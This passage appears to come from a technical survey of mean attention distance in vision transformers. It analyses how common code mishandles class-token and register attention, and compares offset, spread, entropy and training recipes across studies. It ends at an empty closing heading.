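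Large models show a clearer exception. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined "outlier" patch tokens, whose vectors are unusually long. According to the summary in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), these tokens occur mainly in uninformative areas such as plain backgrounds. They are poor for predicting a patch's position or reconstructing its pixels, but better than ordinary patch tokens for classifying the whole image. The other patch tokens keep their local information.

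Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced part of this behaviour to the class token. They studied DINOv2-L, a large vision transformer trained without labels, on 100 photographs. The affected background patches began to attend strongly to the class token around layer 13, and this reached a peak of 40% of their attention in layer 15. The patches' vectors became much longer only from about layer 17.

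Ma and colleagues tested whether the class token was a cause of the long vectors by limiting how much attention patches could give it and redistributing the rest among the other tokens. Tighter limits produced shorter vectors. When they blocked this attention completely, the average length in the affected patches fell from 523 to 124, while other background patches stayed near 50. The affected patches had taken in information about the whole image through the class token. Mean attention distance assigns no distance to this route because the class token has no position.

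## The published code and the treatment of the class token

The class token has no position, so every program that computes mean attention distance has to handle it separately. One widely copied program leaves out the attention that patches give to the class token and does not rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. A head that attends mostly to this token can then look far more local than it is.

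Raghu wrote the program, and Simon Kornblith, a co-author of the 2021 comparison with ResNets, posted it on GitHub. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul adapted it for their tutorial on the Keras website. The copyright notice in the posted program is from 2022, so the program may differ from the one used for the 2021 plots.

### What the code does

The first of the program's two functions builds the table of distances between patches. It numbers the patches row by row, starting from 0 at the top left, and calculates each patch's row and column from its number. On a grid 14 patches wide, for example, patch 17 is in the second row and fourth column.

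The second function applies this table to the attention weights. These are its main steps:

| Code | Effect |
|---|---|
| `num_patches = attention_weights.shape[-1]` | Counts the tokens |
| `length = int(np.sqrt(num_patches))` | Takes the square root, rounded down, as the width of the grid |
| `assert (length**2 == num_patches)` | Stops the program if the number of tokens is not a perfect square |
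| `attention_weights*distance_matrix` | Multiplies each weight by its distance |
| `np.sum(mean_distances, axis=-1)` | Adds up the results for each query patch |
| `np.mean(mean_distances, axis=-1)` | Averages over the query patches |

The result is one distance for each head on each image. Users have to average over images themselves.

With 197 tokens, the program calculates a grid width of 14 and stops because 14 times 14 is only 196. The class token therefore has to be removed first. Raghu's version leaves this to the user, while the Keras version does it inside the function by deleting the first row and column of the weights. For "distilled" models, which learn partly from another network's outputs and have a second extra token for this purpose, it deletes the first two rows and columns.

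This check always catches a class token that was left in by mistake, because adding 1 to a square number never gives another square. It misses other errors. A widescreen image cut into 16 by 9 patches has 144 tokens, which is 12 squared, so the program would accept the weights and measure distances on a 12 by 12 grid that does not exist. The program also does not check that each patch's weights add up to 1.

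### The missing renormalisation

Softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to 1 over all 197 tokens. Without the class token's weight, the other 196 sum to less than 1, and neither version of the code rescales them. In a comment a few lines below the deletion, Roy Gosthipaty and Paul write that the weights add up to 1 because they come from a softmax, but this was true only before the deletion. In a comment under Raghu's code, on a page last active in May 2025, a GitHub user asked whether there was a reason for not renormalising, since the result is otherwise not a proper average.

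The size of the error follows from the formula. If query patch $i$ gives the class token a share $c_i$ of its attention, the code calculates

$$r_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, d_{ij} = (1 - c_i) \sum_{j} \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - c_i}\, d_{ij} = (1 - c_i)\, \tilde r_i$$

where the sums run over patches only and $\tilde r_i$ is the distance after renormalisation. The code's distance is therefore the distance among patches multiplied by 1 minus the class token's share.

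If every query patch in a head gives 90% of its attention to the class token and spreads the other 10% evenly over all patches, the code computes a mean attention distance of about 12 pixels on the usual 14 by 14 grid. This is less than the 16 pixels to the nearest other patch. Renormalising the attention over the patches raises the value to 116.5 pixels, the uniform baseline.

The same rule holds for a whole head if all query patches give the class token the same share. Otherwise there is one more term:

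$$D = (1 - \bar c)\, \tilde D - \mathrm{Cov}(c, \tilde r)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average share, $\tilde D$ is the renormalised mean attention distance, and the covariance is over query patches. The covariance is positive when patches that attend more to the class token also tend to spread the rest of their attention more widely.

Because of this term, published values can't be corrected accurately without the original attention weights. Suppose half the query patches, arranged like the black squares of a chessboard, behave as in the example above, while the other half attend only to an adjacent patch. The code gives 13.8 pixels, and the renormalised value is 66.3 pixels. The class token's average share of attention is 45%, but dividing 13.8 by 0.55 gives only 25 pixels.

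### Which results the error could affect

The error matters most where patches attend strongly to the class token. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied "attention sinks", tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention from many other tokens. The class token was the main sink in the early layers of two DINOv2 models and one OpenCLIP model, which was trained on captioned images. Sinks were also concentrated in certain heads. In the Large DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink on nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

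In such models, the code would greatly shorten the mean attention distances of a few heads in the early layers, where researchers usually look for local heads. Some heads that seem local could instead be attending to the class token.

This is unlikely to explain every local head. Santiago Toledo and Martínez renormalised their weights and still found a head that kept nearly all its attention on the query patch. In the 2021 comparison with ResNets, the heads with the shortest distances resembled a ResNet most, which also suggests that they really were local. The class token is identical for every image before the first layer, so a first-layer head that attends mostly to it can pass on little about the image except through its remaining attention. If that attention were spread widely, the head should have resembled a ResNet as poorly as the global heads did.

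One of the Keras results is harder to interpret. From 1,000 ImageNet images, Roy Gosthipaty and Paul conclude that a transformer trained partly by distillation from a convolutional network has less global attention than an ordinary one. The distilled model has two extra tokens and the ordinary model has one, and the code drops the attention to all of them. If each extra token received 10% of the attention and both models had a distance of 100 pixels among patches, the ordinary model would score 90 pixels and the distilled model 80. The conclusion may still be right, but the plots don't distinguish a real difference from this effect.

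### Ways to handle the class token

Researchers can renormalise the weights, report the class token's share separately, or assign the class token a distance. The published code in effect does the last, because dropping the class token without renormalising is the same as placing it zero pixels from every patch. The table compares the options for four simple heads on the 14 by 14 grid.

| Attention of every query patch | Published code (pixels) | Renormalised (pixels) | Class-token share | Class token placed 116.5 pixels away |
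|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the class token, 10% spread over all patches | 11.7 | 116.5 | 90% | 116.5 |
| 90% on the class token, 10% on itself | 0 | 0 | 90% | 104.9 |
| 90% on itself, 10% spread over all patches | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0% | 11.7 |
| Spread equally over all 197 tokens | 115.9 | 116.5 | 0.5% | 116.5 |

The published code gives the first and third heads the same value, although only the third attends more to its own patch than to the others. Renormalisation gives them different values, but it also gives the first head the same value as the last, even though only a tenth of the first head's attention goes to patches. If a head gave 99.9% of its attention to the class token, the remaining 0.1% would determine its renormalised distance.

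Renormalised weights also equal the weights the head would have if it could not attend to the class token. Ma and colleagues used the same arithmetic when they blocked attention from patches to the class token in DINOv2-L. This shortened the long vectors in background patches and lowered the class token's attention to those patches in the last layer by about 60%. A renormalised distance therefore describes only a head's patch-to-patch attention, and the attention it leaves out can have large effects.

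Mannes and colleagues prevented patches from attending to the class token in two vision transformers, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.6% to 82.8% in one and from 81.3% to 73.3% in the other. In a third model, whose only extra token is a register, blocking attention to that token lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 74.4%. They did not retrain the models, and retraining might have reduced these losses.

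Reporting the share separately keeps this information. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) does something similar for text. It describes each head of the language model BERT with 21 numbers: its attention to four special tokens (two markers, the comma and the full stop), to the token itself, and to words in 16 ranges of distance. For each token these shares add up to 1, so all attention is counted. The drawback is that the heads can no longer be put in a single ranking from local to global.

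Mannes and colleagues also report both mean distance and attention to the extra tokens. They compared the heads that contribute most to position information in normal use with the heads that do most to restore it after the researchers disabled it in the early layers. On average, the restoring heads attended 0.87 patches nearer in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and 0.19 patches nearer in a smaller model. In both models, they gave the extra tokens 0.02 more of their attention. If the weights were not renormalised, a share of 0.02 could shorten the distance of a head with otherwise uniform attention by about 0.15 patches, which would be a small part of the difference in DINOv3 but most of it in the smaller model.

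Assigning a distance to the class token keeps the measure a single number, but the choice of distance is arbitrary. In the second row of the table, a large distance gives a mean of 104.9 pixels for a head whose only attention to patches is to the query patch. One reason to assign a large distance is that the class token collects information from the whole image, but this makes little sense in the first layer, where the token does not yet contain anything from the image.

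In *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026) faced the same question when they designed LocAtViT, a vision transformer that favours nearby patches. LocAtViT adds a bonus to each attention score, which shrinks towards zero as distance increases. The class token gets a bonus of zero, as if it were infinitely far away, whereas the published code for mean attention distance treats its distance as zero.

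For most purposes, the renormalised distance and the class token's share of attention are the most informative pair to report. The distance describes how far a head attends among the patches, and the share shows how much of the head's attention the distance leaves out.

### Registers

Registers cause the same problem because they also have no position in the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* usually adds four of them. With a class token and four registers, a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches enters the model as 201 tokens, and all five extra tokens must be removed before the code will run. The Keras version removes only one or two tokens, so it fails on such a model until the user changes that number. The formula for the error stays the same, but $c_i$ is now the combined share of all the removed tokens.

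Registers make models difficult to compare because they take over attention that would otherwise go to patches, and attention to a register has no distance. In a DINOv2 model with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers absorbed most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and to the class token.

If every query patch in a head gives half its attention to itself and half to one sink, the mean attention distance depends on the sink. The distance is about 80 pixels if the sink is a patch in the corner of the 14 by 14 grid, 43 pixels if it is a patch next to the centre, and zero if it is a register. Renormalisation does not change the zero distance, since all the remaining attention is on the query patch.

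The mean attention distance could even change without retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors in background patches to a small set of neurons and moves the activity of these neurons to an extra token in models that were already trained. The models then performed about as well as ones trained with registers. If attention moves to the extra token as well, the same model can have two different distances on the same photograph.

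### Background patches that act as sinks

Patches that act as sinks have coordinates, so the code includes them like any others, but their positions reveal little about the information they carry. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* examined the patches with unusually long vectors in the largest DINOv2 model, about 2.4% of the total. A simple classifier trained on one such token per image identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary patch token and 87.3% for the class token. The long vectors were worse for predicting a patch's own position, with 22.8% accuracy compared with 41.7% for the others.

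A head that attends to one of these patches in a corner of the sky may therefore be collecting information about the aircraft in the middle of the picture, but mean attention distance measures only how far away the corner is.

Other sinks supply even less information about the image. Fesser and colleagues found that some have value vectors close to zero, so attending to them adds almost nothing. Others add a similar vector to many tokens. When they replaced such a sink's value vector with one from another image, the final patch tokens changed much less than when they inserted an ordinary value vector. In the heads they tested, these sinks made mostly the same contribution for every image.

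Sinks could also contribute to the well-known increase in distance with depth. In all three models that Fesser and colleagues tracked, the main sink changed from the class token in early layers to patches in deeper ones. If each patch gave half its attention to itself and half to the sink, the head's distance would be zero in the early layers and 43 to 80 pixels in the deeper ones, depending on where the sink is, even with no change in the head's preference for near or far patches. It is unclear how much this affects the plots from 2020 and 2021, which show other models.

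One solution would be to remove sink patches along with the class token, but researchers identify them in different ways:

- *Vision Transformers Need Registers* uses the length of the vector, with a cut-off of 150 chosen by hand for one model.
- Ma and colleagues select background patches that receive more attention from the class token in the last layer than any patch on an object does.
- *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) counts every patch that receives more attention from the class token than the class token gives itself.

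These methods can select different patches. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original register study on more models. In DINOv2-L, they found patches that dominated the class token's attention but had vectors of ordinary length. They also found unusually long vectors in DeiT3-S, a small model. The original study had found such vectors in Base-size models from the OpenCLIP and DeiT-III families, but within DINOv2 only in the three largest sizes. Researchers therefore cannot assume that small models have no sinks.

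Hiding the sinks from the model is not a simple fix either. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that once enough of them are hidden, other patches take their place in a rough order. It is safer to leave the model unchanged and calculate the distance twice from the saved attention weights, with and without the patches that receive the most attention. A large difference would show that the result depends on a few sinks. A map of these patches would also help, since *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, associates sinks in vision transformers mainly with uniform backgrounds and other uninformative areas.

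### Patch tokens that grow similar to the class token

Patch tokens can also take on information about the whole image. Hajimiri and colleagues measured this in a Base vision transformer trained on ImageNet by calculating the cosine similarity between every patch token and the class token in each layer, averaged over the validation images. The similarity rose steadily with depth.

They connect this with training, where the loss depends only on the final class token, so nothing directly requires the final patch tokens to describe their own patches. A late head that attends only to the query patch has a distance of zero, but the token it draws on may already contain a lot of information from elsewhere in the image.

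Attention to the class token can produce this similarity, as Ma and colleagues show with a simplified model. It leaves out the value matrices and the MLPs, and assumes that the class token keeps pointing in the same direction. If every patch gives the class token at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention in every layer, then

$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) \rho_\ell$$

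where $\rho_\ell$ is the largest difference between any patch token and the class token in layer $\ell$, divided by the length of the class token. With a share of 10%, the difference falls to at most 54% of its original size after 12 layers. With 40%, it falls to at most 7%. Real models do not meet these conditions exactly, but the calculation shows how attention that the published code counts as zero distance can gradually fill patch tokens with global information.

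Late patch tokens can resemble the class token and still retain information about their own location, so this is compatible with the 2021 finding that patch tokens in the final layer still match their own place in the image. Suppose each patch token is the sum of a vector that all tokens share, pointing the same way as the class token, and a local vector half as long at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity to the class token is then 0.89, although the local vector is still there. A shared vector cannot make a token match its own location better than other locations, so the 2021 result must come from what differs between tokens.

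The loss of local detail may still matter for tasks that need it. Hajimiri and colleagues tested their models on ADE20K, a set of photographs with every pixel labeled as "wall", "tree" and so on, and measured the overlap between predicted and correct regions. The ordinary Base model scored 28.4%, and LocAtViT, whose patch tokens stayed much less similar to the class token, scored 32.6%. LocAtViT also changes how the model combines its tokens before classification, so the improvement does not come from more local attention alone.

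## Six training methods compared, and what distance hides about the shape of attention

Vision transformers with the same architecture can learn to attend over very different distances, depending on the training method. Walmer and colleagues measured these distances in six ViT-B/16 models, using 5,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each of 50 categories.

| Model | Training task | Heads in the last layer |
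|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | Predict the label of an image | All global |
| CLIP | Match images with their captions | All global |
| DINO | Agree with a slowly changing copy of itself on different views of an image | All global |
| MoCo-v3 | Recognise which views come from the same image | All global |
| MAE | Rebuild an image with 75% of its patches missing | Local and global |
| BEiT | Predict codes that stand for the missing patches, about 40% of the total | Local and global |

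In all six models, the average distance started high and dipped around layers 3 to 6, so the models did not simply move from local to global processing. The distance then rose again in the first four models in the table but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT. Walmer and colleagues repeated the measurement on 20 models, from Small to Huge, and found that the curve depended mainly on the training method and much less on model or patch size.

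The six-method comparison presents the early dip as a contrast with the 2021 comparison by Raghu and colleagues. The two results are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because the 2021 plots leave out the middle layers, so they would not have shown a dip at layers 3 to 6.

Walmer and colleagues scale distances to fit the patch grid into a unit square. The uniform baseline on this scale is 0.52 if neighbouring patches are 1/14 apart, or 0.56 if the outermost patch centres lie on the square's edges.

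### Similar distances, different targets

The four models with only global heads in the last layer differ in what they attend to. In the middle and later layers of the supervised model and CLIP, the class token and the patches both attended strongly to a few scattered positions. These positions varied from image to image but were shared by many heads and layers. In DINO and MoCo-v3, the class token mostly attended to the main object.

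Walmer and colleagues suggest that the supervised model and CLIP finish analysing the scene before their later layers, which produce the final output. The scattered positions resemble the attention sinks that other researchers later found in background patches.

A head that attends to a single sink patch can have the same mean attention distance as one that spreads its attention evenly. If every patch attends only to the sink, and the sink is at a random position in each image, the head's mean attention distance over many images is 116.5 pixels on the usual grid. This equals the uniform baseline because every pair of patches counts equally in the long run.

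### Aligned maps and four kinds of local head

To see the shape of local attention, Walmer and colleagues made "aligned" attention maps. They took the attention map of every query patch in all 5,000 images, shifted each map so that the query patch was in the centre, and averaged the results. A head that always attends to the patch on the left then shows a bright spot just left of centre. The aligned maps revealed four kinds of local head:

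- Strict local heads attend almost entirely to the query patch.
- Soft local heads attend to a wider neighbourhood around it.
- Axial local heads attend to a neighbourhood stretched along the row, the column or both.
- Offset local heads attend to a point or region to one side of the query patch, or above or below it.

Offset heads occurred in all 20 models, and some of the larger models had heads with diagonal offsets. In the supervised models and the contrastive ones (DINO and MoCo-v3), offset heads were mostly in the first three to six layers. In MAE and BEiT, they also occurred deeper in the network.

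Averaging can blur these maps. A soft local head may attend to the whole neighbourhood every time, or to one neighbour in each image, depending on what the patches contain. Both patterns produce the same soft spot when averaged over thousands of images. Alignment also blurs heads that attend to a fixed place in the image, since that place has a different offset from every query patch.

#### Earlier descriptions of offset heads

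Kim, Wu and colleagues (2021) described an offset head in *Rethinking the Self-Attention in Vision Transformers* before Walmer and colleagues, who believed they were the first to draw attention to such heads. Kim, Wu and colleagues averaged the attention maps of DeiT-Base over about 1.28 million ImageNet training images without aligning the maps. One head in the fifth layer attended to the patch directly below the query patch. For query patches in the bottom row, which have nothing below them, it attended to the class token instead.

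This switch affects the head's measured distance. If the head followed its rule perfectly, 13 of the 14 rows would have a distance of 16 pixels. Code that drops the class token without renormalising would count the bottom row as zero and give the head a mean distance of 14.9 pixels.

#### Are offset heads necessary?

Walmer and colleagues call offset heads "fundamentally necessary". A convolution can easily detect whether one feature lies to the left of another, because it has separate weights for each position in its window. A soft local head attends symmetrically, so it can detect that two features are close together but can't determine which is on the left. Offset heads give the transformer this directional information.

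The argument is plausible, but finding offset heads in every model shows only that training tends to produce them. Ablating those heads would test the argument more directly. Kim, Wu and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they limited each query patch to the tokens that a head attends to most on average, then trained the model further. With 95% of the connections removed, each query patch could use about nine of the 197 tokens, yet accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Keeping randomly chosen connections instead gave worse results. The average attention patterns therefore seem to matter, although this experiment did not isolate the offset heads.

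Walmer and colleagues also proposed building some directional structure into vision transformers. *LookHere* (2024) does this in a Base model by restricting eight of the 12 heads in each layer to fixed directions and lowering their attention scores as distance increases. The other four heads can attend anywhere.

### Offset and spread

*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* measures how far attention is from being centred on the query patch. It calls this the attention offset, the distance from the query patch to the centre of its attention map. If $p_j$ is the position of patch $j$ and $\tilde A_{ij}$ are the attention weights after renormalisation over patches, the centre $c_i$ and the offset $o_i$ for query patch $i$ are

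$$c_i = \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\, p_j, \qquad o_i = \lVert c_i - p_i \rVert$$

The offset can never be larger than the mean attention distance. Because the weights sum to 1, the vector from the query patch to the centre is a weighted average of the vectors to all the patches. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so

$$o_i = \Big\lVert \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\,(p_j - p_i) \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\, \lVert p_j - p_i \rVert = \tilde r_i$$

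where $\tilde r_i$ is the mean attention distance of query patch $i$. Averaging both sides over query patches and images gives the same inequality for the whole head. The two values are equal when every patch that receives attention lies in the same direction from the query patch. The offset is zero when attention balances out on opposite sides.

The distance and the offset must both use renormalised weights. Suppose positions count from zero at the top left, and the bottom right patch gives 90% of its attention to the class token and 10% to itself. Without renormalisation, its distance would be zero, but the formula would put its centre of attention near the top left corner, giving an offset of 16.5 patches.

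A second formula shows what the offset leaves out. The vector from the query patch to any other patch is the vector to the centre of attention plus the vector from there to the patch. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\, \lVert p_j - p_i \rVert^2 = o_i^2 + s_i^2, \qquad s_i^2 = \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\, \lVert p_j - c_i \rVert^2$$

where $s_i$ is the spread of attention around its centre. The cross term disappears because deviations from the centre average zero. The mean squared distance is therefore exactly the squared offset plus the squared spread. The ordinary mean attention distance, which does not square anything, lies between $o_i$ and $\sqrt{o_i^2 + s_i^2}$.

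The table below applies these formulas to three invented heads, for a query patch in the left half of the 14 by 14 grid, at least two patches from the edge.

| Attention of the query patch | Mean attention distance (pixels) | Offset (pixels) | Spread (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the patch two columns to the right | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Equal shares for the patches two steps up, down, left and right | 32 | 0 | 32 |
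| 75% on itself, 25% on the patch eight columns to the right | 32 | 32 | 55.4 |

All three heads have the same mean attention distance, but they combine information differently. The first copies information from one nearby patch. The second averages four patches, so its output no longer shows which information came from which side. The third mostly keeps each patch's own information and adds some from more than half an image width away.

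#### Rows and columns

Offset and spread also don't distinguish a head that attends along its row from one that attends along its column. Dividing the squared distance further into horizontal and vertical parts would separate the two.

This difference can affect the model. In vision transformers that encode position by rotation, Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six layers, restored them in the last six, and tested how well a simple classifier could then read each patch's row and column. In one model, leaving the rotations off in head 6 of each later layer lowered the recovery of row information by 5.2 percentage points and of column information by only 0.1. Mean attention distance counts a step along a row the same as a step along a column, so it cannot show this specialisation.

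### Nine heads that imitate a convolution

Direction matters most when several heads work together. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer with nine heads can compute any convolution with a three-by-three window, provided that its attention can depend on the offset between positions and its heads are wide enough. In their construction, each head puts all its attention on a different position in the window. The layer's output at position $q$ is then

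$$y_q = \sum_{h=1}^{9} x_{q+\Delta_h} W_h$$

where $x_{q+\Delta_h}$ is the token at offset $\Delta_h$ from $q$ and $W_h$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to it. This is the formula for a convolution, apart from a constant. ConViT starts training with a softer version of the same arrangement.

With 16-pixel-wide patches and a query patch away from the edges, the head that attends to the query patch itself has a distance of zero. The four heads that attend above, below, left and right each have a distance of 16 pixels, and the four diagonal heads each have a distance of 22.6 pixels. A plot of mean attention distance would therefore show the nine heads as only three dots. Each head's offset equals its distance, and its spread is zero.

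The average distance of the nine heads is 17.2 pixels. A single soft local head that gives equal attention to the same nine patches also has a distance of 17.2 pixels, but it calculates

$$y_q = \Big(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{h=1}^{9} x_{q+\Delta_h}\Big) W$$

If the left and right neighbours swap places, this output stays the same. The nine separate heads can use different matrices for the two sides, for example to subtract the right side from the left and detect a vertical edge.

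Cordonnier and colleagues also checked whether training produces such heads. They trained a model with six layers of nine heads on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each head attended according to position alone, and its centre of attention started at a random offset and could move during training. In the fourth layer, the centres ended up in a grid around the query position. The first two layers stayed mostly local, while deeper layers also placed some centres further away. The model reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as a small ResNet.

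When attention could also depend on content, some heads in the second and third layers still attended at a constant offset from the query position. This result came two years before Kim, Wu and colleagues described the head in DeiT-Base.

In a further version, each head could also stretch its area of attention. Some heads then attended to a very thin stripe, and others attended almost equally to the whole image. Cordonnier and colleagues removed 15 of these heads, out of 54 in total, and accuracy returned to its earlier 93.4% after a little more training. Some layers were left with too few heads to imitate a three-by-three convolution, so this model did not need the complete set in every layer. It could also do without the nearly uniform heads, although mean attention distance would have counted them as global.

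### Attention entropy

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, whatever the distance. For query patch $i$ it is

$$H_i = -\sum_j \tilde A_{ij} \ln \tilde A_{ij}$$

Entropy is zero if all attention goes to one patch, and $\ln k$ if $k$ patches receive equal shares. The maximum on the 14 by 14 grid is $\ln 196$, or 5.28. Taking $e^{H_i}$ converts entropy into a number of patches, which is often easier to interpret. The three heads in the earlier table, all with a distance of 32 pixels, have entropies of 0, 1.39 and 0.56, equivalent to 1, 4 and about 1.8 patches.

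Attention entropy does not depend on where the patches are. A query patch next to the centre of the grid could divide its attention equally among the four patches beside it or among the four corner patches of the image. The entropy is 1.39 in both cases, but the mean attention distance is 16 pixels in the first and 147 in the second.

#### Distance, entropy and differences between heads

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) used distance and entropy together to compare three Base-size vision transformers: DeiT, MoCo v3 and SimMIM. SimMIM learns by predicting the pixels of missing image regions, much as MAE does.

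In DeiT and MoCo v3, some heads in the lower layers had low entropy, while most heads in the higher layers spread their attention widely. SimMIM had both focused and broad heads in every layer. Its attention distances also varied within each layer, and their average fell slightly with depth. This agrees with what Walmer and colleagues found in MAE and BEiT.

Xie and colleagues describe DeiT as more local in its lower layers and more global in its higher ones. This is compatible with a dip at layers 3 to 6, because those layers are in the lower half of a 12-layer model, although the supervised models in the two studies were trained differently.

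They also found a link between attention distance and the difficulty of SimMIM's task. Using a different architecture, Swin, they varied the size and number of the missing regions and calculated the average distance from a missing pixel to the nearest visible one. When this average was between 10 and 20 pixels, attention distances were small and the models had the highest accuracy after further training.

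Two heads can have the same distance and entropy and still attend to different patches, as the heads one step left and one step right of the query patch do. Xie and colleagues therefore also calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between heads in the same layer. For two sets of attention weights $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(A \,\Vert\, B) = \sum_j A_j \ln \frac{A_j}{B_j}$$

This measure is zero if two heads distribute their attention identically and large if one attends strongly to patches that the other ignores. In SimMIM it was large in every layer. In DeiT and MoCo v3 it fell with depth and was close to zero in the last three layers, so the global heads there attended to nearly the same patches.

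Xie and colleagues argue that this loss of variety harms performance on other tasks. A supervised model retrained to locate human joints in photographs did better when they first removed two to eight of its last layers. Removing layers from a model trained to predict missing regions did not improve its performance. However, they measured KL divergence in ordinary vision transformers and removed layers from SwinV2, which limits attention to windows. The late layers of the supervised model may also have been too specialised for classification, whatever their heads attended to.

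#### The effect of averaging heads

Averaging the attention maps of several heads before calculating entropy can change the result. Each of the nine heads that imitate a convolution has an entropy of zero, but their average attention covers nine patches equally and has an entropy of 2.20. Entropy should therefore be calculated for each head and image before averaging.

Mean attention distance is a weighted sum, so averaging the heads' distances gives the same result as averaging their attention first and then measuring its distance. For the nine heads, both are 17.2 pixels. A layer average therefore cannot show whether each head attends broadly or several focused heads cover different areas.

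Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, examined the class token's attention, which mean attention distance would exclude, in the last layer of a large DINOv2-style transformer. In the ordinary version, the heads attended mainly to the centre of the image. With an added training objective that rewards the model for linking selected heads to a particular region, different heads attended to different places, and the average over heads covered a wider area.

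### A map of heads by distance and entropy

Santiago Toledo and Martínez plot each head of their small vision transformer as a point, with distance and entropy as the axes. They compute both from the renormalised weights, so the plot describes only attention between patches. They divide entropy by $\ln 64$, its maximum on their 8 by 8 grid, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Distance is again a fraction of the grid's diagonal. Uniform attention has an entropy of 1 and a distance of about 0.42. Even a head that always attends to the farthest corner would have a distance of only 0.79.

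With the plain training recipe, every head had a distance above 0.31 and an entropy above 0.55. Santiago Toledo and Martínez describe these heads as global and diffuse. That description is too broad, since an entropy of 0.55 corresponds to equal attention over about ten of the 64 patches. A distance of 0.31 is also below the uniform baseline, so the heads with the lowest distances slightly favoured nearby patches.

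The recipe with three additions produced one first-layer head with a distance of 0.008 and an entropy of 0.047, equivalent to about 1.2 patches. A head that gives 95% of its attention to the query patch and 5% to another patch one or two steps away would have roughly these values. Entropy alone could not show that the main target is the query patch, since a head that always attends to one distant patch also has low entropy.

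#### Which part of the recipe made attention local

To find the cause, Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained the model on CIFAR-100 with every combination of the three additions: CutMix, AutoAugment and label smoothing. AutoAugment changes the colours and geometry of training images, and label smoothing makes the target labels less absolute.

| CutMix | AutoAugment | Label smoothing | Accuracy | Lowest distance of any head |
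|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| No | No | Yes | 49.2% | 0.315 |
| No | Yes | No | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 55.6% | 0.210 |
| Yes | No | No | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 55.1% | 0.024 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 60.3% | 0.009 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 63.4% | 0.008 |

CutMix clearly had the largest effect. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that it forces the model to recognise objects from parts of an image, which encourages the early layers to use local details. DeiT's training recipe also includes CutMix, which may be one reason its lower layers become local even when it is trained only on ImageNet.

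The paper concludes that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality, but its results suggest that it does. Adding AutoAugment lowered the minimum distance in all four pairs of otherwise identical recipes, for example from 0.315 to 0.210. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The very local head may also be specific to CIFAR-100. With CutMix and the other additions, the lowest distance was 0.199 on CIFAR-10 and 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. Both values are about half the uniform baseline, while the lowest distance on CIFAR-100 was near zero.

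The table also shows that accuracy can improve without a very local head. CutMix and AutoAugment each raised accuracy to about 55% when used alone, but the lowest head distance was 0.021 with CutMix and 0.254 with AutoAugment. Raghu and colleagues had suggested that early local attention may be important for good performance. In this small model, however, AutoAugment worked about as well as CutMix despite producing almost no local attention.

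## Pixel-sized patches and the effect of image resolution

Every vision transformer described so far has some locality built in, whatever its heads learn, because it combines the pixels of each patch into one token before attention begins. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, removed this step by making every pixel a token. They compared this model's attention distances with those of a model that uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

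### Single pixels as tokens

A 224 by 224 image would give 50,176 pixel tokens, which is too many for ordinary attention, so the team shrank the ImageNet photographs to 28 by 28 pixels. At that size, the pixel model, ViT-B/1, has 784 patch tokens and ViT-B/2 has 196. Both models have 12 layers of 12 heads and must learn from data which tokens are neighbours.

The pixel model classified 76.1% of images correctly and ViT-B/2 75.7%. The usual method of shrinking photographs blends neighbouring pixels, which might have brought some locality back. When the team instead kept single pixels and discarded the rest, the pixel model still reached 75.6%, while ViT-B/2 fell to 70.5%. Good accuracy on these small images therefore did not require built-in locality.

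Nguyen and colleagues divided distances by image size and plotted the sorted heads in groups of four layers. In the early layers, the pixel model attended more locally than ViT-B/2. In the middle layers, its distances grew clearly with depth, while those of ViT-B/2 followed no consistent order. The two models were similar in the last four layers, where distances rose from layer to layer.

The difference in the early layers is probably real. The uniform baseline is 0.52 of the image width for both models, so the scale is the same. A finer grid gives slightly higher values for the same area of the image. A head in ViT-B/2 that attends only to the query patch has a distance of zero, but a head in the pixel model that attends equally to the same four pixels has a distance of 0.03. The pixel model's lower distances must therefore come from attention to smaller areas. One likely reason is that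 ViT-B/2 combines the closest pixels before its first layer, whereas the pixel model can combine them only through attention.

When the central pixel was the query, some attention maps from the first four layers already highlighted the main object in the photograph. The mean attention distance of such a head depends on the object's size, so a short distance does not necessarily mean that the head attends to pixels because they are nearby.

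### Can attention be small and still far away?

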